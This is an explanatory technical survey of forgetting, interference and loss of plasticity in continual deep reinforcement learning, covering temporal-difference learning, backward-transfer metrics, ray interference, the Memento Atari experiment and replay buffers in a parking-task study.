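# Forgetting and loss of plasticity in continual deep reinforcement learning

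## How a deep reinforcement learning agent learns, and why its data keep changing

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network stores what the agent has learned. Researchers have used the method to train programs that play Go and video games, to control robots and to tune language models. Most other neural networks train on a dataset that someone collected beforehand, but a reinforcement learning agent gathers its own data as it learns. Those data change over time, which is called non-stationarity.

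A network that trains on changing data can get worse at an earlier task after training on later data, which is called forgetting. It can also become worse at learning anything new, which is called loss of plasticity.

Forgetting has been studied for longer than loss of plasticity. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen coined the term "catastrophic interference" for what is now more often called "catastrophic forgetting". They had trained a small network on 17 addition problems involving the number one and then on 17 involving the number two. After a single learning trial on the twos, the network no longer answered the ones correctly. Its answers got worse even on 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets. In a companion experiment, a network learned two lists of paired items when trained on them together, but forgot the first list when trained on one after the other. The network could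 therefore store both lists, and the forgetting came from training on them in sequence.

### States, rewards and values

At each time step, the agent observes the state $s$ of its environment, such as the picture on a game screen, and takes an action $a$. The environment returns a number, the reward $r$, and moves to a new state. The agent's policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The aim is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, so later rewards count for less.

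Rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them, with delays that can run to thousands of time steps, as Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) noted in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Many agents therefore learn a value function, which estimates how much discounted reward will follow from a state if the agent keeps to its policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left(r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots \mid s_0 = s\right)$$

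The action-value function $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows the policy $\pi$ afterwards. An agent with accurate action values can act by choosing the action with the highest value.

To estimate a value, the agent could play to the end of an episode and add up the rewards. Temporal-difference learning does not wait that long. After a single step it applies the update

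$$V(s_t) \leftarrow V(s_t) + \alpha\left(r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The expression $r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$ is the target, and the whole bracket is the temporal-difference error. Suppose the current estimate for a state is 5, the agent receives a reward of 1, and it lands in a state whose estimate is 10. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the target is 10 and the error is 5, so a learning rate of 0.1 moves the estimate from 5 to 5.5.

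Note that the target contains $V(s_{t+1})$, which is itself an estimate. Training an estimate towards a target that is partly made of the learner's own estimates is called bootstrapping. When the agent keeps a separate table entry for every state, the procedure converges to the correct values under suitable conditions, as Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains. A neural network offers no such assurance. Its weights $w$ serve all states at once, and the update becomes

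$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\left(r_{t+1} + \gamma V_w(s_{t+1}) - V_w(s_t)\right)\nabla_w V_w(s_t)$$

Updating the estimate for one state now also changes the estimates for other states, by an amount that depends on the inner product of their gradients. It can also change the target, which the update treats as a constant. The update rule therefore does not perform gradient descent on any fixed objective, and it can diverge.

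Murphy retells Leemon Baird's example of how temporal-difference learning can fail. There are seven states and every reward is zero, so the true value is zero everywhere, and setting all the weights to zero would represent it exactly. Yet when the training data come from a policy other than the one being evaluated, temporal-difference learning drives the weights to infinity. The example combines an approximate value function, bootstrapping, and data from another policy, which researchers call the deadly triad.

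### Replay buffers, target networks and four standard algorithms

Deep reinforcement learning mostly uses these ingredients, with techniques meant to control their effects. On-policy methods avoid one of them, off-policy learning, by training on data that the current policy has just produced and then discarding it. Off-policy methods can learn from data that any policy produced, including older versions of the agent. Q-learning is off-policy because its target, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, uses the best next action according to the current estimates, whatever the agent did next.

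An off-policy agent can therefore store each transition (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay buffer and train on batches drawn from it at random. Mnih and colleagues illustrated why this helps with an agent that learns only from its latest experience. When its best action switches from moving left to moving right, its training data shift from the left-hand side to the right as well. This feedback between actions and data can trap the weights in a poor solution or make them diverge. A replay buffer smooths the shift by averaging over many past policies. Theirs held only the most recent million frames, with new ones overwriting the oldest. A buffer also lets the agent reuse each transition, and the number of gradient updates per environment step is called the replay ratio.

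Target networks delay and smooth the target's movement but do not stop it. The agent keeps a second copy of the value network and computes targets from that copy. It either refreshes the copy only occasionally or updates the copy's weights as a slow moving average of the main network's.

Four algorithms come up throughout the literature on forgetting and plasticity:

- DQN, the deep Q-network of Mnih and colleagues, combines Q-learning with a convolutional network and a replay buffer, and learned to play Atari games from raw pixels (a 2015 version added the target network).
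- Rainbow, by Hessel, Modayil and colleagues (2017), in *Rainbow*, puts six separate improvements to DQN into one agent.
- SAC, which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Soft Actor-Critic*, is an off-policy method for continuous actions that trains a policy network alongside a value network and adds a bonus for acting randomly.
- PPO, from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, is an on-policy method that collects a fresh batch, makes several passes over it, and clips the objective to discourage large changes in the policy.

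### Three sources of change

An agent's data change partly because its own policy determines which states it visits. *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Igl, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual pattern, in which a random policy early in training stays close to the starting states, and the agent reaches states further and further away as the policy improves. The network's inputs therefore shift as the agent learns.

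Bootstrapping also changes the agent's learning targets, even if the policy never changes. Suppose a corridor has three states, A, B and C, and the agent always walks forward and receives a reward of 1 on leaving C. All estimates start at zero, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and for simplicity each update moves an estimate all the way to its target. On the first walk, only C has a nonzero target. On the second, B's target becomes 0.9, while A's is still 0. On the third, A's target rises to 0.81. The agent saw the same transitions each time, but A's target changed because the estimate for B had changed. Errors in the estimates spread from state to state in the same way. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, lists errors that bootstrap into future errors among the basic difficulties of the field.

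In practice the policy also changes, and this changes the true values, because a state is worth more when the agent acts well there. Igl and colleagues count this as a separate type of non-stationarity. It too makes the network's target move.

The last source of change is the environment, whose rules or rewards can change regardless of what the agent does. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) represents this as a sequence of transition functions $P_0, P_1, \dots$ and reward functions $R_0, R_1, \dots$, each of which applies until a given time step, when the next replaces it. Research on continual reinforcement learning usually studies this case, using a series of tasks. For example, in *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nolle, Dusparic and colleagues (2026) trained simulated cars to park in perpendicular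 spaces, then in spaces at two diagonal angles, then in parallel ones, for 500,000 steps each.

Only the change from outside the agent requires a new task. The visited states shift and the targets drift "even under fixed environment dynamics" (*Stable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Isotropic Gaussian Representations*, 2026). An agent that plays one Atari game from start to finish therefore learns from a changing stream of data, without being told where one phase ends and the next begins.

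Changes in the data that come from the agent's own learning are not always easy to separate from changes in the environment. In their survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024) report a classification of Atari games by how their inputs change over time. Some games barely change. In Asterix, new items appear regardless of how the agent plays, while James Bond shows new material as the player progresses. The James Bond program stays the same, but when an agent becomes good enough to reach a new part of the game, the effect on its network may be much like that of a new task.

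### Measuring forgetting

The standard measure of forgetting comes from supervised learning. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, train a model on $T$ tasks in order and test it on all of them after each one. Let $R_{i,j}$ be the performance on task $j$ just after training on task $i$. Backward transfer is then

$$\mathrm{BWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,i} - R_{i,i}\right)$$

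The metric averages, over every task except the last, the final performance minus the performance just after the model learned that task. A large negative number means catastrophic forgetting, while a positive one means that later training helped with earlier tasks. In the parking experiment, where success rates run from 0 to 1, PPO scored −0.904, so it lost nearly everything it had learned about the first three kinds of space.

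The formula for forgetting varies between papers. *Self-Composing Policies for Scalable Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports the drop for each task and flips the sign, so that positive numbers mean forgetting. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) also measures the drop from the model's best performance on a task. If an agent scores 60 just after learning a task, rises to 75 while it learns the next one and ends at 55, its forgetting is 5 points by the usual measure and 20 from its peak.

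Backward transfer is an average, so a gain of 20 points on one task can hide a loss of 20 on another. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) separates the two effects, using "backward transfer" only for the improvement and "forgetting" for the damage. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) describes a floor effect, in which an agent that never learned the early tasks gets an excellent score because it has nothing to forget. The paper's remedy is to report how many tasks the agent learned to a set standard and to measure relative drops only on those tasks. Backward transfer also requires a list of tasks with known boundaries, which an agent on a single game does not have.

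### Measuring loss of plasticity

For plasticity the comparison is with a different network. Klein and colleagues collected the definitions in use and proposed one that covers most of them. In simplified form, take the network's current weights $\theta$ and a set of fresh random weights $\theta_{\text{init}}$. Train both on the same data with the same optimiser and the same budget, and compare the losses they reach:

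$$\text{loss of plasticity} = L\left(\mathrm{Train}(\theta)\right) - L\left(\mathrm{Train}(\theta_{\text{init}})\right)$$

Here $L$ is the error on the new task, so lower is better. A result of zero means that the network's history has done no harm, a positive result means that a new network would have done better, and a negative result means that earlier training helped. The full definition allows an intervention on the weights before training, such as a reset, so researchers can use the same quantity to evaluate remedies.

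The measured loss of plasticity depends on the training budget. A network that learns slowly but eventually succeeds shows a loss under a short budget and perhaps none under a long one. The measurement also depends on whether error is computed on training data or unseen data. Igl and colleagues trained an image classifier for 2,500 passes through its data and corrupted or withheld part of the data during the first 1,000. By the end, accuracy on the training images was almost the same as without the disturbance, but accuracy on unseen images was clearly lower.

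Forgetting and loss of plasticity can occur separately, as an invented example shows. Suppose a fresh agent reaches a score of 80 on any task. Agent 1 learns task A to 80 and then learns task B, after which its score on A is 10. Its backward transfer is 10 − 80 = −70, which is catastrophic forgetting. But given the same training on A again, it returns to 80, as a fresh agent would, so on this test it has lost no plasticity. Agent 2 also learns A to 80 and still scores 80 on A at the end, so its backward transfer is zero. But it has lost plasticity, because it reaches only 30 on task C, 50 points below a fresh agent.

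Agent 2 would pass a test on old tasks but fail a test of new learning, and Agent 1 would do the opposite. The score of 30 on C is inconclusive without the fresh agent's 80 for comparison, because C might be a hard task. Experiments that move an agent from one Atari game to the next need a fresh agent's score on each new game for the same reason.

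## How learning about one state changes the predictions for others

A network uses the same weights for all states, so correcting its estimate for one state also changes its estimates for others. Researchers call these changes churn when they affect states outside the training batch. Sometimes the changes help, because what the agent learned in one state also holds in another. Harmful changes are called interference, which can happen within a single game as well as between tasks.

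### The first-order effect of an update

Training on state $s$ changes the weights by $\alpha\,\delta(s)\,\nabla V(s)$, where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, or step size, and $\delta(s)$ is the temporal-difference error. For a small step, the output for another state $s'$ changes by roughly its own gradient times the change in the weights:

$$V_{\text{new}}(s') - V_{\text{old}}(s') \approx \alpha\,\delta(s)\,\nabla V(s')^{\top}\nabla V(s)$$

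So the estimate for $s'$ changes by the product of the step size, the error at $s$, and the inner product of the output gradients at $s$ and $s'$. The formula leaves out terms that grow with the square of the step size, which can matter when the step size is large.

A model with two weights shows how training on one state can raise, lower or leave unchanged the estimate for another. Let $V(s) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, where $(x_1, x_2)$ are the features of the state, so the gradient is the feature vector. Let state A have features (1, 1), B (1, 0), C (1, −1) and D (0, −1). Suppose the error at A is 2 and the step size is 0.1. Training on A adds 0.2 to each weight, which raises A's estimate by 0.4. B's estimate rises by 0.2 because its inner product with A is 1. C's estimate doesn't change because its inner product with A is 0, and D's falls by 0.2 because its inner product with A is −1.

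A positive inner product does not mean that the update helped. If B's estimate was already too high, raising it by 0.2 made it worse. With the targets held fixed, half the squared error at $s'$ changes by about

$$-\alpha\,\delta(s)\,\delta(s')\,\nabla V(s')^{\top}\nabla V(s)$$

The error at $s'$ therefore shrinks if the two states need corrections in the same direction and their output gradients point the same way, or if both the corrections and the gradients point in opposite directions. Without its factor of $-\alpha$, this expression is the inner product of the two loss gradients, which researchers call gradient alignment. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, call the product of output gradients "function interference" and the product of loss gradients "loss interference". They use "interference" for helpful effects too.

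When values are stored in a table, updating one state doesn't change the predictions for others. Each state has its own weight, so the gradient of its value is 1 for that weight and 0 for all others, and the inner product of the gradients for any two different states is zero. The drawback is that the agent learns nothing about a state until it visits it.

Liu, White and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a practical measure of interference for reinforcement learning*, compared an agent using tile coding with DQN agents in a small world of two rooms with different goals. Tile coding uses a fixed set of features, and here the rooms had none in common, so training in one room did not reduce the agent's performance in the other. The DQN agents, which could generalise across the rooms, trained for 10,000 steps in the first room and 70,000 in the second, then returned to the first. Their performance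 there had dropped, even though the input always included the room number. One agent, using the RMSProp optimiser, never recovered its best policy. Another, using the Adam optimiser, relearned the room more slowly than an agent starting from scratch, so it had lost plasticity as well as its old skill.

### The neural tangent kernel and unstable Q-learning

The inner products for all pairs of inputs form a matrix $K$. Each diagonal entry measures how strongly an update on one input changes the output for that input, and the off-diagonal entries measure how strongly it changes the outputs for other inputs. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) named this matrix the neural tangent kernel, or NTK, and proved that it stays constant during training if the network is infinitely wide. In a real network the kernel changes as the network learns, so two states that barely affect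 each other early in training may affect each other more later.

Achiam, Knight and Abbeel (2019), in *Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning*, used the kernel to write the expected Q-learning update for all state-action pairs at once:

$$Q_{\text{new}} \approx Q + \alpha K D\left(\mathcal{T}Q - Q\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{T}Q$ is the list of targets, and $D$ is a diagonal matrix of how often each pair occurs in the replay buffer. The deadly triad enters the formula as function approximation in $K$, off-policy data in $D$ and bootstrapping in $\mathcal{T}Q$. If $K$ is the identity matrix, the formula is Q-learning with a table, which converges if the agent keeps sampling every pair and the step size is small enough.

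For a kernel that does not change, Achiam and colleagues proved that the update brings the estimates closer to the correct values if the step size and the off-diagonal entries are small enough. The limit on the off-diagonal entries depends on the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and equal sampling of all pairs, the absolute values of the off-diagonal entries in each row must add up to no more than 1/199 of the diagonal entry. Almost no useful network would meet this condition, but an agent that violates it need not diverge. Achiam and colleagues call the condition "extremely restrictive" and acknowledge that it may not explain why linear methods often work.

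They also describe how divergence could start when some state-action pairs are missing from the buffer. In a table, the values of these pairs would stay at their initial settings, which would be wrong but would not grow. In a network that generalises strongly, updates for other pairs change these values too. If the values drift upwards, bootstrapping carries the increase into the targets for pairs that are in the buffer, and training on those higher targets raises the values of the missing pairs again.

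Achiam and colleagues tested this account by building an algorithm that multiplies the errors in each batch by the inverse of the batch's kernel, which cancels the effects of the batch's members on one another. The algorithm learned stably on standard simulated robot tasks without a target network. This is reasonable evidence that generalisation between states contributes to the instability, although the correction requires a lot of computation.

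The kernel is an approximation in practice. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) points out that standard NTK theory does not fit the small batches and shifting data of reinforcement learning. Optimisers that use momentum or adaptive step sizes also make the actual update differ from the plain gradient. To find out how far an update spreads, researchers often measure the outputs before and after making it.

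### Ray interference

Interference can also affect the order in which an agent learns. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, worked this out exactly for a problem in which the agent sees one of two contexts and chooses one of two actions. It receives a reward of 1 if the action matches the context and 0 otherwise. The problem has no bootstrapping and no sequence of states.

The policy has three weights. The weight $\theta_1$ applies only in context 1 and $\theta_2$ only in context 2, while $\theta_3$ is a shared bias towards action 1. With $\sigma$ for the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, the chances of choosing correctly in the two contexts are

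$$J_1 = \sigma(\theta_1 + \theta_3), \qquad J_2 = \sigma(\theta_2 - \theta_3)$$

Raising $\theta_3$ makes action 1 more likely everywhere, which is right in context 1 and wrong in context 2. Write $a = J_1(1-J_1)$ and $b = J_2(1-J_2)$. The gradients are then

$$\nabla J_1 = a\,(1, 0, 1), \qquad \nabla J_2 = b\,(0, 1, -1)$$

Their inner product is $-ab$ and their lengths are $a\sqrt{2}$ and $b\sqrt{2}$, so the cosine of the angle between them is −1/2 at every level of skill.

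The agent follows the gradient of $J_1 + J_2$. Each skill improves at a rate equal to the inner product of its own gradient with that total:

$$\dot{J}_1 = 2a^2 - ab, \qquad \dot{J}_2 = 2b^2 - ab$$

The squared term is the skill's gain from its own training, and $ab$ is its loss from training the other skill. Suppose the agent chooses correctly 30% of the time in context 1 and 5% of the time in context 2. Then $a = 0.21$ and $b = 0.0475$. Even though the agent trains equally on both contexts, $J_1$ rises at a rate of about 0.078 while $J_2$, which measures the weaker skill, falls at about 0.0055.

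Supervised training from the same starting point improves both $J_1$ and $J_2$. The learner is told the right action and maximises $\log J_1 + \log J_2$. The cosine is still −1/2, but $J_1$ rises at about 0.095 and $J_2$ at about 0.057. This happens because supervised training weights the two contexts' gradients by $1 - J_1 = 0.7$ and $1 - J_2 = 0.95$, so the context with more left to learn has more influence on the shared bias. In reinforcement learning the weights are 0.21 and 0.0475, so the context where the learner already performs better dominates the update.

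The reinforcement learning weights contain an extra factor of $J$ because the agent generates its own data. In this problem a wrong action brings no reward and therefore no update, so the agent learns less often when it performs worse. For example, an agent that chooses correctly one time in twenty in context 2 learns there only one time in twenty.

The second skill declines whenever $2b < a$, in what Schaul and colleagues call a winner-take-all region. As the first skill approaches perfection, $a$ shrinks towards zero and the interference disappears, but by then $J_2$ may be very low. At $J_2 = 0.01$, with the first skill complete, the second improves at a rate of only about 0.0002, compared with 0.125 at $J_2 = 0.5$. The learning curve therefore plateaus for a long time before rising again.

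Schaul and colleagues calculated a 59% chance of starting in a winner-take-all region when skill in both contexts is close to zero and every ratio between the two skills is equally likely. In their simulations, 20% of runs that started from low performance passed through a plateau where the rate of improvement fell to 0.00001 or less. The problem went away when they stopped the skills from sharing weights, by using a table or separate networks, or when they broke the link between performance and data, by using supervised training or collecting data with random actions. Mixing in just 10% random actions keeps the learning signal from vanishing at zero skill. Some of the researchers were surprised that off-policy data, which usually causes trouble, can help here.

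The plateaus got worse with more skills. With eight contexts, agents typically learned roughly three skills first and then the rest one at a time, each after a plateau exponentially longer than the last. Schaul and colleagues suggest that the last skill takes longest because performance on it has been declining throughout the earlier stages, and because the agent has to find weight changes that don't disrupt the skills it has already learned.

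It is less certain how much of this applies to a deep network playing a game. A game may consist of parts that compete for the same weights, such as avoiding ghosts and eating them in Ms. Pac-Man, but the researcher isn't given a list of those parts. Schaul and colleagues note that some agents trained on many tasks show no visible plateaus, perhaps because learning one task helped with the others.

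Later work on language models found similar effects. *POPE* (2026) describes on-policy training on a hard problem mixed with an easy one. When the two were unrelated, reward on the easy problem rose early and progress on the hard one stalled. A closely related easy problem slightly sped up learning. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers tended to raise average accuracy but lowered the share of problems a model solved at least once in 256 attempts. It attributes this partly to on-policy sampling, because the problems a model already solves well supply most of the learning signal.

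### The Memento experiment

Schaul and colleagues had suggested that interference was likely in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with many rooms and few rewards. To test this, Fedus, Ghosh and colleagues (2020), in *On Catastrophic Interference in Atari 2600 Games*, trained a Rainbow agent with an exploration bonus on the game. The agent quickly reached a score of about 6,600 and stayed there, even with further training or a larger network.

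They then trained another agent, which they called the Memento agent, starting every episode from the point where the first had stalled. It used the same algorithm but had its own weights, so it could learn about the later rooms without damaging the policy that had led there. The Memento agent reached a maximum score of 14,500.

Fedus and colleagues repeated the experiment across the Atari suite. The launch point was the moment when the original agent first reached its highest score in an episode from its replay buffer. The Rainbow version improved on the original in 75% of games and the DQN version in about 74%.

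| Change to the original agent | Median gain |
|---|---|
| Rainbow, with a Memento agent | 25% |
| DQN, with a Memento agent | 17% |
| Rainbow, trained for twice as long | 3.3% |
| Rainbow, with a doubled network | 7.4% |

(An appendix to the paper reports no median gain for the doubled network, so 7.4% may be too high.) The Memento agent also needed only 5 million frames to match the median gain that the longer-trained agent made in 200 million.

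The controls suggest that extra training time and extra capacity don't explain the gain. Exploration is harder to rule out. Fedus and colleagues point out that the first agent's buffer already contained experience from beyond the plateau, so the agent had reached the later rooms and failed to learn from them. But the Memento agent spent all of its time there, so it had much more of this experience to learn from. Starting every episode from the same state may also make the task easier. When they used a varied set of starting states, the median gain for Rainbow fell to 11.9%, though a larger fraction of games improved.

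Fedus and colleagues obtained more direct evidence by measuring prediction errors. They divided each game into segments, each containing all the states with the same score. They trained the network on one segment at a time, with the target network frozen, and recorded how the temporal-difference errors changed in every segment. This gives a matrix whose entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the relative change in error on segment $j$ after training on segment $i$. Negative entries off the diagonal indicate generalisation, and positive ones indicate interference.

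| Game | Errors in other segments | Did the Memento agent improve much? |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Fell in most cases | No |
| Qbert | Fell in most cases, but rose in the opening segment | No |
| Montezuma's Revenge | Rose in all the others among the first five segments | Yes |
| Breakout | Often rose, most sharply in earlier segments after training on later ones | Yes |

The pattern fits the interference explanation well, though four games are too few to establish it for the whole suite. Breakout is the surprising case because learning about later play made the agent's predictions for earlier play worse, even though the game has no rooms or separate stages.

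Mixing old and new experience in a replay buffer only partly protected against this in Montezuma's Revenge. Rainbow samples transitions with large errors more often, and early in training its batches came almost entirely from the first segment. Later the agent alternated between segments. Uniform sampling removes the preference for large errors, but the contents of the buffer still shift as the agent spends more time near the limit of what it has learned.

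The Memento agent may have done better simply because its network was new. A freshly initialised network has all its plasticity, while the original had already trained for 200 million frames. If the original had lost the ability to learn, a fresh network would get past the plateau even if interference had played no part in causing it.

Fedus and colleagues started one Memento agent with random weights and another with a copy of the original agent's weights. In Montezuma's Revenge, both passed the plateau quickly. Across the Atari suite, Rainbow did better with copied weights, and its 25% gain comes from that version. Loss of plasticity in the weights therefore cannot be the main reason Rainbow stalled, since the copy had the same weights and could still learn. The copy did have an easier job, because it could overwrite what the original knew about the start of the game. A network with somewhat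 reduced plasticity might manage that easier job and still fail to learn the whole game.

For DQN, by contrast, random weights did better than copied ones. The old DQN network could have lost some plasticity, or its features could have been a poor starting point for the later states. The gap was small for both algorithms.

### Why temporal-difference learning favours networks that generalise little

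A network whose updates stay local would avoid the damage that spreading updates can do, but it would have to learn about every state separately. Bengio and colleagues found that temporal-difference learning tends to produce such networks. Their gradients for different states are only weakly aligned, and an update for one state has little effect on the predictions for others.

To compare reinforcement learning fairly with supervised learning, Bengio and colleagues turned image classification into a game. The agent begins with an 8-by-8-pixel window at the centre of an image. At each step it can move the window to reveal more of the image or name a class, and the episode ends after a correct answer or 20 steps. The researchers trained ordinary classifiers and value-based agents on the same images, with networks of various sizes. They compared the alignment of the output gradients with the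 generalisation gap, the difference between performance on training and test images.

Among classifiers, stronger alignment went with a larger generalisation gap, with a correlation above 0.9. Among value-based agents with enough training data, the relation was reversed, and the networks with the weakest alignment had memorised their training data and generalised worst. However, when Bengio and colleagues pooled all training set sizes, the negative correlation for value-based agents was too weak to show a clear trend. Networks trained by ordinary regression behaved similarly, so bootstrapping may not explain all of the difference between classifiers and value-based agents.

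Their Atari experiments are more directly relevant to bootstrapping. They made one update and measured how the error changed at states up to 30 steps before and after it. When the network trained towards fixed targets from an expert agent, an update also reduced the error for roughly ten steps in either direction. With Q-learning, the benefit to neighbouring states was less than a tenth as large and faded faster.

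Bengio and colleagues also varied the amount of bootstrapping. The algorithm TD($\lambda$) blends targets computed over different numbers of steps. At $\lambda = 0$ it uses the estimated value of the next state, and as $\lambda$ approaches 1 it relies more on the rewards the agent actually received. In Ms. Pac-Man, a higher $\lambda$ made the gradients at neighbouring states more similar. This is some of their best evidence, because the expert data the network learned from stayed the same.

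One proposed explanation is that an update's effect on other states depends on the signs of their errors. In a row of six states with no rewards and no discounting, each state's target is the estimate for the next state. If the estimates are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, every state before the last has an error of +1, so an update that raises one estimate and its neighbours moves them all in the right direction. If the estimates are 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 2, the errors are just as large but alternate between +1 and −1, so the same kind of update moves about half of the estimates in the wrong direction.

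Such inconsistencies can fade as the network converges in ordinary regression, but in temporal-difference learning they feed into the next targets. Among DQN agents trained on Ms. Pac-Man, those with strongly aligned gradients and frequent sign changes between neighbouring states performed much worse than the rest. Bengio and colleagues derived how an update changes alignment, and found that alignment tends to fall when two similar states have errors of opposite sign. They present this as a hypothesis and say that a full account of the mechanism "remains elusive".

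In *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022) found another reason, which applies even when values are stored in a table. Suppose every estimate is too high by 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99. Each target is then too high by 0.99, so the temporal-difference error is only −0.01 and the mistake disappears very slowly. Now suppose the estimates are alternately too high by 1 and too low by 1 from one state to the next. When a state's estimate is too high, its target is now too low by 0.99, which gives an error of −1.99. The alternating mistake therefore shrinks 199 times as fast as the uniform one.

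Under temporal-difference learning, an error pattern that the environment's transitions multiply by $\mu$ decays as $e^{-t(1-\gamma\mu)}$, where $\mu$ is 1 for a uniform pattern and −1 for an alternating one. The network therefore fits the jagged parts of the value function first and the smooth parts last. Training on full returns, without bootstrapping, would shrink uniform and alternating errors at the same speed. A network generalises best from the smooth parts, but it learns them only after early training on targets that differ sharply between neighbouring states.

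Lyle and colleagues tested whether this affects deep networks. For each state in a sample, they made one update and recorded how the outputs for the others changed, then calculated the approximate rank of the resulting matrix. A table has full rank because each update changes only its own entry, while a model with a single weight has a rank of one. In DQN agents trained on Atari games with frequent rewards, the rank started low and rose well above that of a randomly initialised network. Without rewards it stayed low, as the theory predicts, because there were no sharp changes in value to fit.

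The same study compared policy and value networks on Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. A value network trained only with temporal-difference errors had a higher rank early in training than networks that also learned from the policy gradient. Lyle and colleagues then trained fresh networks to copy the final policies of PPO agents. In several games the copies scored much better on new levels than the originals, and in the others they did about as well. The final policies evidently contained structure that a fresh network could generalise from when its training targets were fixed.

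Weak generalisation has costs, but it also limits the feedback that Achiam and colleagues described, and some researchers encourage it on purpose. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions*, Lan, Vasan and Mahmood (2025) replaced the usual activation functions, which determine each unit's output, with ones whose gradients are zero for most inputs. Value-based agents with these functions forgot less and needed less data and memory.

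### Measuring interference during training

The Memento experiment shows what happens after an agent has stalled. It offers no way to follow interference while an agent learns. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a measure that needs only stored transitions. For an update from weights $\theta_t$ to $\theta_{t+1}$, and a sample of $B$ transitions, it is

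$$\max\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\left(\delta_i(\theta_{t+1})^2 - \delta_i(\theta_t)^2\right),\ 0\right)$$

This is the average increase in squared temporal-difference error, or zero if the error fell. After a small step on one transition, the squared error at another changes by approximately minus the step size times the gradient alignment of the two. Measuring the errors directly avoids that approximation and takes less computation, since it requires no gradients.

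The measure misses some harm because it detects interference only when an update raises the average squared error across the sample. If an update lowers the squared error by 3 on one transition and raises it by 1 on each of two others, the average falls and the measure records no interference.

Liu and colleagues applied it to a version of DQN that keeps its behaviour fixed for a few hundred updates at a time, so that changes in the policy would not affect the results. They averaged the interference within each of these periods, then took the mean over the worst tenth of periods, because a few very bad updates can ruin an agent whose average interference is low. They also calculated how far the agent's performance had fallen below its previous best after each period, and averaged the worst tenth of these drops.

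They trained 360 agents with target networks and 360 without, varying the buffer size, the network width and the length of the periods. The tasks were Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole, and Acrobot, where it swings up a jointed arm. With target networks, interference correlated strongly with the size of the drops in performance. Without them, many agents were too unstable for the measure to be informative, because interference can't damage knowledge that an agent never gained. Target networks reduced both interference and instability. Wider networks tended to have more of both, which fits the small benefit that Fedus and colleagues saw from doubling Rainbow's network.

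A correlation cannot show that interference caused the drops. Poor exploration or a bad mix of data in the buffer might cause both the interference and the drops, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not carefully control for either factor. A better test is to reduce interference and see whether performance becomes more stable.

They did this with what they call online-aware algorithms, which look for weights that will still give small errors after several further updates. If $U_B^n(\theta)$ stands for the weights after $n$ ordinary updates on data $B$, and $L_B$ for the mean squared error on those data, the objective is

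$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_B\left[L_B\left(U_B^n(\theta)\right)\right]$$

The tested version makes 5 to 20 trial updates from the current weights $\theta$ to reach $\theta_n$, then moves $\theta$ part of the way towards $\theta_n$. Repeating this favours weights from which updates on different batches move in similar directions.

Without target networks, the method greatly reduced interference and drops in performance on both Cartpole and Acrobot, and the agents collected more reward. Batches 10 to 40 times larger did not have the same effect, so the benefit did not come simply from processing more data. Adding a term that directly rewards gradient alignment worked less well than the method. With target networks, there was less interference to begin with, and the method helped noticeably in Cartpole but only slightly in Acrobot.

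This supports a causal role for interference. However, the objective also rewards updates that improve the predictions for other states, so the experiment cannot show whether the benefit came from less harm or from more useful generalisation. Both tasks are also far smaller than an Atari game. Liu and colleagues suggest that interference may contribute to the failures of agents that gradually lose the ability to fit new targets, but they did not test this.

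## Forgetting earlier tasks, and the methods that protect them

Forgetting is easy to observe when an agent learns a series of tasks, because researchers can pause training at any point and test the agent on every earlier task. Nolle and colleagues trained a simulated car to park for 500,000 steps on each of four kinds of parking space, which differ only in their angle. They compared the on-policy agent PPO, the off-policy agent SAC, and Drama, which learns a model of its environment and trains a PPO agent on experience that the model generates.

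When training switched from perpendicular spaces to the first diagonal ones, PPO and Drama lost most of their skill at perpendicular parking almost immediately. SAC kept the skill throughout the second task and began to lose it only around step 1.25 million, halfway through the third.

Nolle and colleagues attribute the delay to SAC's buffer, which holds a million transitions and overwrites the oldest first. Until step 1 million, the buffer contains every transition from perpendicular parking, so SAC is in effect training on both tasks. By step 1.25 million only a quarter of the buffer comes from perpendicular parking, and by step 1.5 million none of it does. The timing fits this explanation well, but comparing buffers of several sizes would test it more firmly.

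Although Drama's model of how the car moves should be useful for all four tasks, it did not prevent forgetting, probably because the policy trained inside the model was still specific to the current task.

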